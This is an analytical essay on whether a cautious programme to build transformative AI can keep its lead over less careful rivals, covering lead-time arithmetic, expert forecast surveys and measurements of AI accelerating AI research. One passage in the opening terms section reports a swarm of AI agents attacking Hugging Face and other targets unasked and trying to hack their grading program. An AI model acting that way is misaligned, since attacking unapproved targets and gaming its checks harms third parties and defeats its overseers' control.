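# Can a slow, careful programme to build transformative AI hold out against less cautious developers?

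## The question and the time budget behind it

On 12 September 2026, leaders of the rival AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed slower development of the most advanced AI models so that safety work could keep up. Critics replied the same day that slowing down would let less scrupulous adversaries, above all China, catch up (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Both sides could be right, since hurrying may cause a catastrophe that a developer may also fail to prevent by slowing down, if a less cautious one takes the lead.

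The worry is decades older than today's systems. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, recounts I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Academic models of AI races date from the 2010s. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) described the dilemma in nearly its present form: moving too fast could lead to catastrophe, but moving too slowly could let someone less cautious cause it. In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the first widely signed call for a pause.

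Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that call made little sense at the time. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that nobody had a good use for the extra months, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or attack a computer network, so studying them would have revealed little about how stronger models would go wrong. He is right that extra time helps only if people use it well, but he seems to dismiss the call too quickly, because governments could have used the time to develop the tools for checking AI developers that they still lack.

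### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, so an AI boom on the scale of the internet's arrival would not qualify. Karnofsky gave this definition in 2016 in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Most newcomers took the term to mean something much smaller. To correct them, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

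The term "transformative AI" describes the AI's effects and does not specify how capable it is, a distinction that LessWrong's *Transformative AI* also draws. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. A huge workforce of AI systems, each about as good as a competent engineer, might transform an economy even if none of them were superintelligent.

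The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given date and the companies that build them. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run models. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) defines it more broadly, to include human values and norms, and acknowledges that different people's intentions may conflict. As an example of failure, Amodei points to an incident in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal, but he fears the same behaviour in a more capable swarm.

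Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable successors, which in turn speeds up progress. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the full form, in which a system designs and develops its successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that no system had done this yet. By September, Amodei saw the process starting across the industry, and it was one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

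### Pacing and pausing

Pacing means running frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it, whereas a pause stops the training of more capable models for a time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes a concrete version of pacing that caps the compute companies use for research and development but lets them keep selling and deploying their existing models. Amodei's version also allows training to continue, but it requires companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

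In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin blames a certain fatalism for the industry's reluctance to pause, even if the danger is serious. People who believe that somebody will eventually build the technology see no point in stopping indefinitely. They hope that slowing development slightly will leave enough time to put safeguards in place first.

Pacing is harder to define, though. It is possible in principle to establish whether a company has stopped a training run, but judging whether it is developing "slowly enough" requires a standard, and in September 2026 the industry had none. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists some candidates: capability thresholds, the allocation of computing power, and how a company splits its resources between serving current models and building new ones. Anthropic notes that a credible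 pause needs an agreed trigger, an agreed condition for lifting it, and somebody to adjudicate, all of which are also missing.

The difference matters less to the race with less careful developers than it might seem. Either way, the cautious party reaches a given level of capability later than it could have, and the length of that delay is what matters.

### The time budget

A cautious programme is an effort to build transformative AI that deliberately moves slower than it could so that safety work can keep up. A rival is a developer, company or state that gives less weight to safety and keeps going at full speed. The lead is how far the cautious programme is ahead of the rival, measured in months of progress. If a rival's best model today matches what the cautious programme had five months ago, the lead is five months.

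A cautious programme can last only if its safety work is ready by the time a rival reaches the same dangerous capability. Suppose the leader at full speed would reach that capability in month *T*, its safety work will be ready in month *S*, and the rival will get there in month *R*. The programme holds if *S* ≤ *R*. Subtracting *T* from both sides gives *S* − *T* ≤ *R* − *T*, which means the delay that caution imposes must not exceed the lead. With invented numbers, if the leader could arrive in month 12, the safety work needs until month 20 and the rival arrives in month 18, then caution delays the leader by eight months against a lead of six, leaving the time budget two months short.

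Amodei applies the same inequality to countries. He writes that the democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over those of authoritarian states, since a longer delay would let Chinese projects that had not slowed down move ahead. He also believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Parrack puts the American lead in research and development at a few months, far less than a year or two. Both figures are rough. Amodei does not claim that six months would be useless, and Parrack thinks the American advantage should be measured in compute, where it is ninefold, rather than in months of research.

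Meeting the condition does not guarantee safety, because a company can waste the time. A company that cannot meet it can also choose not to race. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, discusses a developer that slows down or stops, even though it will fall behind, because it refuses to be the one that risks destroying humanity. (Carlsmith, like Amodei, works at Anthropic, but he writes in a personal capacity.) Such a developer can still publish safety research for others to use, but it no longer has the most capable systems, and the developers still racing continue to create the danger.

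The time budget is also more complicated than the algebra makes it look. Carlsmith's basic argument is that developers need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure the next stage is safe, so a leader that has enough time at one stage may have to find enough again at the next, with a smaller lead. If AI is speeding up research, a three-month lead represents a wider gap in capability than it did before. The leader may also get more safety work done in those months, if AI is speeding that up as well. Nobody can know in advance which level of capability will be dangerous, so a prudent leader has to leave a margin for error.

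### Four ways to balance it

The leading developer can use the lead it already has to slow down, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This needs nobody else's consent, but it gives the developer only as many months as it is ahead. There may not be many of them if every company is sprinting to build up a lead that it can later burn. The developer can't count on all of those months either, because a rival can steal a model, copy the methods behind it, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for as long as another state could take much of it overnight.

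A second approach is to slow rivals by denying them inputs, most obviously compute, which pushes *R* back without changing *S*. In a May 2026 essay about competition with China, Anthropic described compute as the most important ingredient for frontier models and urged the United States and its allies not to make catching up easier. Better security at the leading companies also slows rivals by keeping models and methods from them. The people targeted do not see these as safety measures. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who say that American advocates of slowing down and their opponents share the aim of containing China. That view makes it harder to win China's agreement, for anyone who also hopes to get it.

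The third way is agreement. If everyone near the frontier slows down together, *R* moves back by as much as the leader's own date, and the lead survives. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this, because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The leader still has a time budget under an agreement, but it depends on the nearest rival that never signed or that cheats, rather than on the nearest competitor. Anthropic warns that the temptation to cheat is enormous, because whoever carries on in secret while the others wait could take the lead.

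The last way is to make caution take less time, which brings *S* forward. Carlsmith puts much of his hope in automated alignment research, where AI systems do the safety work that human researchers are too few and too slow to do. An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 gives some idea of the possible gain. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of AI agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, so the result is evidence of speed on well-defined tasks and much weaker evidence about open-ended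 ones.

Parrack adds a more mundane way to save time, which is to avoid setbacks. By October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevents such delays, the time saved offsets part of the time spent on caution.

### Who is cautious, and who is not

The claim that whoever slows down will be overtaken means different things depending on who is slowing down. That could be one company acting alone, all the frontier companies in one country, a government or group of allies running a single project, or rivals such as the United States and China acting under a pact. In general, a broader cautious group has a larger lead over its nearest outside competitor but is harder to assemble.

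Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives rough times for safety work in several of these cases: two to nine months for a leading company acting alone, one to three years for an effort that the American government secures, and about ten years under strong international cooperation. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* has a similar range for the lone leader, one to twelve months before a trailing American or foreign company overtakes it. These figures are planning assumptions that nobody has measured, but they vary so widely that who the cautious party is may matter more than how skilfully it uses each month.

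The less cautious developers also vary, and the nearest is usually a domestic competitor. Leicht and Singer observe that if even one major developer breaks with the others, almost as much risk remains as before. A domestic competitor is at least subject to the same legislature and courts as the company that wants to slow down, which is why Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within a country than between countries.

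Domestic law cannot bind a foreign state, which in nearly all of this debate means China. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering, but Singer thinks its position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. So "less cautious" describes a developer's behaviour at a given time, which may change.

A less cautious developer may also have no wish to slow down. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky says that too many of the players genuinely want to race, and he rejects the common picture in which everybody wants to slow down and only competition prevents it. An offer of mutual restraint can win over a reluctant racer, but a willing one will slow down only if it changes its mind or runs out of inputs.

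The third kind of rival may not exist yet. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download and modify. A later entrant can start from such a model without paying for the work that went into it, and the developer can't recall the model once thousands of people have copied it. This rival starts well behind the others, but nobody has a list of such entrants to invite to a negotiation, and each new release of open weights lets them start from a more advanced point.

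## When researchers and forecasters expect transformative AI

The time budget starts from *T*, the month in which the leading developer could reach a dangerous capability if it worked at full speed. Planners usually estimate *T* from surveys of experts, which disagree by decades. Some of the disagreement is about AI itself, but a surprisingly large part comes from how the organisers worded the question, whom they asked, and how they processed the answers.

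### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

For several years the standard reference was the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) by AI Impacts, a research group that had asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016 and 2022. In October 2023 the group emailed people who had published at six leading machine-learning venues in 2022, offering them $50 to take part. The emails reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question.

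The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, which the group defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The group told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that nothing badly disrupted science in the meantime. Pooling the 1,714 answers gave a 10% chance of reaching that point by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than the 2060 date from the 2022 round, about one year before.

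AI Impacts asked other respondents about the "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than humans. Their 774 answers gave a 50% date of 2116, which was 48 years earlier than the date given in 2022 but still 69 years later than the date for tasks. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because machines that beat humans at every task should also be able to do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Even if an occupation is more than a set of tasks, the difference seems unlikely to account for 69 years.

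### How separate answers become one date

None of the respondents had to name 2047 for it to become the headline. Half of them gave the years by which they put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%, and half gave their probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, so each person supplied three points. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve from the gamma family to each person's points, showing the probability of arrival by every date. It then averaged the curves, *F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*, and read off where the average crosses 50%. Both the fitting and the averaging call for judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

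Curve fitting matters most for respondents who expect a long wait. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance within ten years, 10% within twenty and 20% within forty. They haven't said when the chance reaches 50%. A gamma curve fitted to the three points reaches 50% after about 120 years, while a lognormal curve, which fits almost as well, takes about 160. Both curves also eventually approach 100%, so neither can represent the view that transformative AI may never arrive.

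The choice of average can matter even more. Suppose three invented respondents have median waits of 5, 20 and 100 years, and each has the simplest gamma curve, with a constant chance of arrival per year. The averaged curve crosses 50% after about 18 years, while the middle respondent's median is 20 years and the mean of the three medians is 42. If the most sceptical respondent's median rises from 100 years to 1,000, the averaged curve crosses 50% at 22 years, the middle median stays at 20 and the mean jumps to 342. Averaging curves is therefore a sensible way to stop a few extreme sceptics from dominating the 50% date. But respondents who expect the shortest waits contribute most of the probability in the early years. In the original example, the averaged curve reaches 10% in under two years, compared with three for the middle respondent. The same effect probably explains much of the 10%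 chance by 2027 in the real survey.

### The expert panel in 2026

A survey from 2023 is now out of date. The best recent source is the panel introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP, which has made forecasts in regular waves since the summer of 2025. It includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments), and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the organisers reweight to match the American population.

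The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panellists answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then estimated the year in which this will happen, assuming that it does.

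The median expert put the probability of transformative AI at 80% and expected its arrival in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the probability at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is tempting to read 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But the dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which the panel ever agrees that AGI has arrived. Multiplying through gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. (Medians of separate answers don't combine exactly, so these are approximations.)

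Another question in the same wave is closer to this field's definition of transformative AI. It uses the writer Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9, a technology of the millennium. For AI's impact by 2040, experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, the level of the rise of humans. Levels 9 and 10 together make a 35% chance that AI's impact will be at least on the scale of agriculture's within 14 years. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers.

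The experts think AI is more likely to have transformed society by 2040 than to have met their own standard for AGI. These forecasts may be inconsistent, but they could also be reasonable, because the standard covers every non-physical occupation and AI could transform society while still being bad at a few of them.

### Near-term forecasts against events

Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet, but the panel also made shorter-term forecasts that can already be compared with results. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that the model completes with a given success rate. When the eighth wave of the survey opened, the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the best figure by the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median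 member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel also estimated when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, and METR had just recorded a doubling in under three weeks, so an expert date of 2030 looks much too late. (One new model can produce a jump, and the next may be smaller. It would need to be a lot smaller.)

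Experts also underestimated progress on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In the November and December 2025 wave, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a member of the panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened.

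The largest misses were in mathematics. When the panel started, only 23% of the experts expected AI to have largely solved FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. By September 2026, the best score was 94%. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, by 2040. AI seems to have solved one that same September. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for an achievement of that kind was about 2054. Todd includes his own forecast among the misses, since he had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

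He blames two mistakes for forecasting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he forecast a rate between the faster and slower trends. He also misread benchmark scores. Low scores tend to multiply rather than rise by fixed amounts, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, though it looks trivial. Other forecasters may well have made the same mistakes.

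The economic forecasts are the best reason to hesitate before moving every date in every survey sharply forward. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. AI companies' revenue did grow faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. But transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, and the cautious forecasters have predicted those much better than they have predicted capabilities. It is still unclear whether large effects are merely late, or whether capability in mathematics and programming is a weaker guide to them than it seems.

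It is also unclear whose forecasts to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 participants, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on those questions. The tournament also covered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, so this is only indirect evidence about AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over a longer period, and the organisers hope to learn more when the questions about 2030 resolve. Todd finds that experts beat superforecasters on AI specifically, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The July 2026 update to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's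 2025 Predictions* (2026) also puts progress at about three quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario.

### The dispute over the three scenarios

One early result from the panel got more attention than it deserved. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030, and in November 2025 it announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

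*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) points out that the institute had instead asked panellists to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Nobody can tell from a predicted share of votes how likely an expert thinks a scenario is, because experts with very different beliefs about AI can predict the same share. An expert who thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, and that the whole panel will recognise it if it comes, expects on average that 30% of the votes will go to "rapid". An expert who is certain that progress will be ambiguous, and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid, gives the same answer.

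A co-author of the report defended the design in a reply to Bouchard. Asking people to predict the panel's later judgement lets the organisers score the answers and reward accuracy, even though no official body will rule on whether progress was "rapid". This is a fair reason to ask the question, but not to present the answers as probabilities. The institute corrected the report's wording in December 2025.

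Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was so ambitious that it would anchor people's expectations too high. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Bouchard thought this was nearly AGI. The report's author replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened, so they must have read it differently from Bouchard.

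The complaint about method is sound, because people who expect stagnation can't express that view on a scale whose lowest step already assumes substantial progress. The claim that the slow scenario was too ambitious now looks weaker. In that scenario, AI systems in 2030 still rarely find new solutions to difficult problems, but Todd notes that AI had already solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

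### Safety leaders and Metaculus

People who work on AI safety expect much earlier dates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. They asked when this would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. The middle half of respondents put their 50% date between 2031 and 2036, and the latest 50% date was 2045, which is earlier than the LEAP experts' median.

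The definitions explain some of the gap, but each is stricter than the other in one respect. The summit's definition includes physical work, which makes it harder to meet, and some respondents said they would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer work alone. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work but requires near-top performance in every such occupation.

The need to automate physical work could delay transformative AI. In December 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for a reliable general-purpose household robot was mid-2032. Bouchard cites this as evidence that even a community known for aggressive AI forecasts expected robots later than in LEAP's slow scenario.

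Selection probably explains more of the attendees' agreement. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away has less reason to spend a career on its dangers and is unlikely to be invited to a summit about them. The attendees may know more than other experts, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### What moves the answers

Selection bias is an old problem in these surveys. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Of their 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). *When Will AI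 Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, deliberately raised the bar to a machine that does everything better and more cheaply than people.

AI Impacts surveyed a broader sample, but researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, which is mildly reassuring, but AI Impacts didn't check whether it affected the dates they predicted.

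Wording can matter even more than selection. Bouchard describes a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" and saw some examples of rare events. Very small probabilities are unusually hard to express, so a question about dates is unlikely to produce a distortion that large. Still, the definition of AGI in LEAP's eighth wave isn't entirely consistent. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary uses the 90th percentile, while a footnote refers to top human performance.

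Experts also disagree widely, and nobody has established why. When LEAP asked how likely AI was to help substantially in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, the most confident quarter of the experts said at least 81%, and the least confident quarter said 30% or less. Profession doesn't explain the differences. In LEAP's first three waves, only 7.8% of comparisons between economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers showed statistically significant differences, not much more than would be expected by chance.

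Researchers' 50% dates barely changed for years, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares a date of 2058 from the 2016 survey with 2060 from researchers first contacted in 2019. Among people who took part in both surveys, the date moved later, from 2062 to 2076. LEAP's panellists have changed their forecasts more gradually. Over nine months, the experts' average on the Technological Richter Scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

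A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now, so a run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that the current medians are still too late. The slip to 2076 shows that forecasts can also move later, so this inference has limits. But LEAP's eighth wave closed in May 2026, before the summer's mathematical results, and it would be surprising if the same people still gave 2050 today.

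### What a planner can take from the spread

The time budget compares the delay that caution imposes with the lead over the nearest rival, and moving every developer's arrival date by ten years changes neither. An earlier date does leave less time to prepare. A government that needs eight years to develop ways of checking a rival's data centres will have them in time if AGI arrives in 2050 but not if it arrives in 2033.

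Preparing for the early part of the forecast range makes sense even if one believes the later medians, because a verification method that is ready in 2028 will still be useful in 2040. But a developer that uses up its lead by slowing down in 2028 will no longer have it in 2040. Survey dates can therefore justify starting the preparations now, but they are far too imprecise for a developer to use in deciding when to slow down.

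Forecasts of when AI will reach human level also give little indication of how fast progress will be afterwards. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and to estimate how soon machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty. It also asked about the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years if AI did nearly all research; 29% thought this argument was likely to be broadly correct and 47% thought it was unlikely to be. The significance of a six-month lead depends heavily on whether progress speeds up this much.

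No question in these surveys measures the gap between the first developer and the next, but one sets that gap aside. AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. About 35% wanted slower progress, 38% wanted faster, and 27% preferred the current speed. This suggests that in 2023 many researchers would not have chosen to slow down even if doing so gave rivals no advantage.

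## What the laboratories and those who watch them closely expect

The LEAP experts' answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s. The people who build frontier models, and the few outsiders who study them closely, mostly talk about 2027 and 2028. Most of them also reason differently, starting from how much AI already speeds up AI research.

### What the companies have said

Anthropic's *2028* (14 May 2026) is the clearest statement from a frontier company of when it expects transformative AI. It describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" to exist. The essay assumes this date, and its purpose is to argue for tighter controls on China's access to chips.

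Anthropic had earlier predicted powerful AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave that about a 6% chance and called the prediction too vague to test. The 2028 date is easier to meet because it allows more time.

Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research and development by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. *Pacing the Frontier*, a staff letter from July 2026, says more vaguely that the companies believe they "could be close". The letter has 1,386 signatures, but nobody knows how many employees read it and declined to sign, so it can't be treated as a survey.

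### What staff report about their own work

Few surveys of laboratory staff exist, and apparently no public survey has asked a representative sample when transformative AI will arrive. Most of the available evidence is about how much AI helps people with their own work.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI tools made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed probably overstates the benefit because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth the effort. In answer to a consistently worded question, respondents said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. They forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, a smaller rise than the year before.

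In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used one of its staff surveys to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, its framing was poor and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, based on other evidence.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff were saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted with emoji reactions, which colleagues can normally see, so the polls were a poor way to collect independent opinions.

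Controlled experiments would be better, but they have become hard to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025, and it began a second trial that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust the new data. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse. Participants often ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

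### Why the automation of research matters most

A company can make better models by using more compute or better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines the two in a measure called effective compute. The gain from one model to the next is how many times the older model's compute developers would have needed to match the newer model with the older algorithms. If a company doubles its compute and its new algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold.

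New chips take years to plan and build, but thousands of copies of a model that can do research can start work as soon as it exists, so recursive self-improvement through better algorithms could be very fast. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* calls the extreme case a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which capabilities improve vastly within months or years, mainly because developers use their compute more efficiently. A forecaster who expects this will give a much earlier date than one who extends today's trends, even if they agree about what AI can do now.

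Faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments still have to wait for compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster for overall progress to double. It puts the speedup needed at about eight times in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Anthropic thought that doubling progress would take about ten times the fourfold gain it had observed, which implies a factor of about 40.

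If progress follows a power law, *P* = *L*^*a*, where *L* is the speedup of labour and *P* the speedup of progress, the three estimates give values for *a* of about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19. If Anthropic's staff really were 12 times faster in October, progress would be 2.9, 2.3 or 1.6 times faster. The AI Futures Project calculates that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, so either the staff overrated their own speedup or Anthropic's pessimistic conversion is closest to the truth.

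### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The AI Futures Project derived its figure from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of a frontier company's research so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

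Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is a composite score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks, adapting an index by the research group Epoch AI. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted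 the data about equally well.

Including models from every developer lowers the ratio to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Brinsa points out that Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger than it is.

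METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors mattered more in late 2025. 80% of the extra 0.9 in a ratio of 1.9 is about 0.7, which is consistent with the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 for the speedup due to AI alone. The interviews provide evidence for both AI and other factors. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

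Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most for forecasts.

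### Are companies close to automating AI research?

IFP tested this claim in the summer of 2026, before METR's results. It found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but much less on how far automation would speed up progress in AI's capabilities.

It split research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. The evidence on engineering is strong. The length of tasks that models could complete had been doubling about every seven months, and Anthropic's models sped up model training more than humans did in the same limited time. The evidence on taste is weaker because it comes from one company grading its own models on its own work. Eight months of Anthropic's internal data showed its models improving rapidly at open-ended tasks, where they must choose among several approaches.

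In a simple METR forecasting model, AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, about four years after the date company leaders gave. Even that might not cause an intelligence explosion, because, IFP warns, full automation could be needed just to keep capabilities growing at their current rate. Training data could also run short, or gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, might not carry over to messier work.

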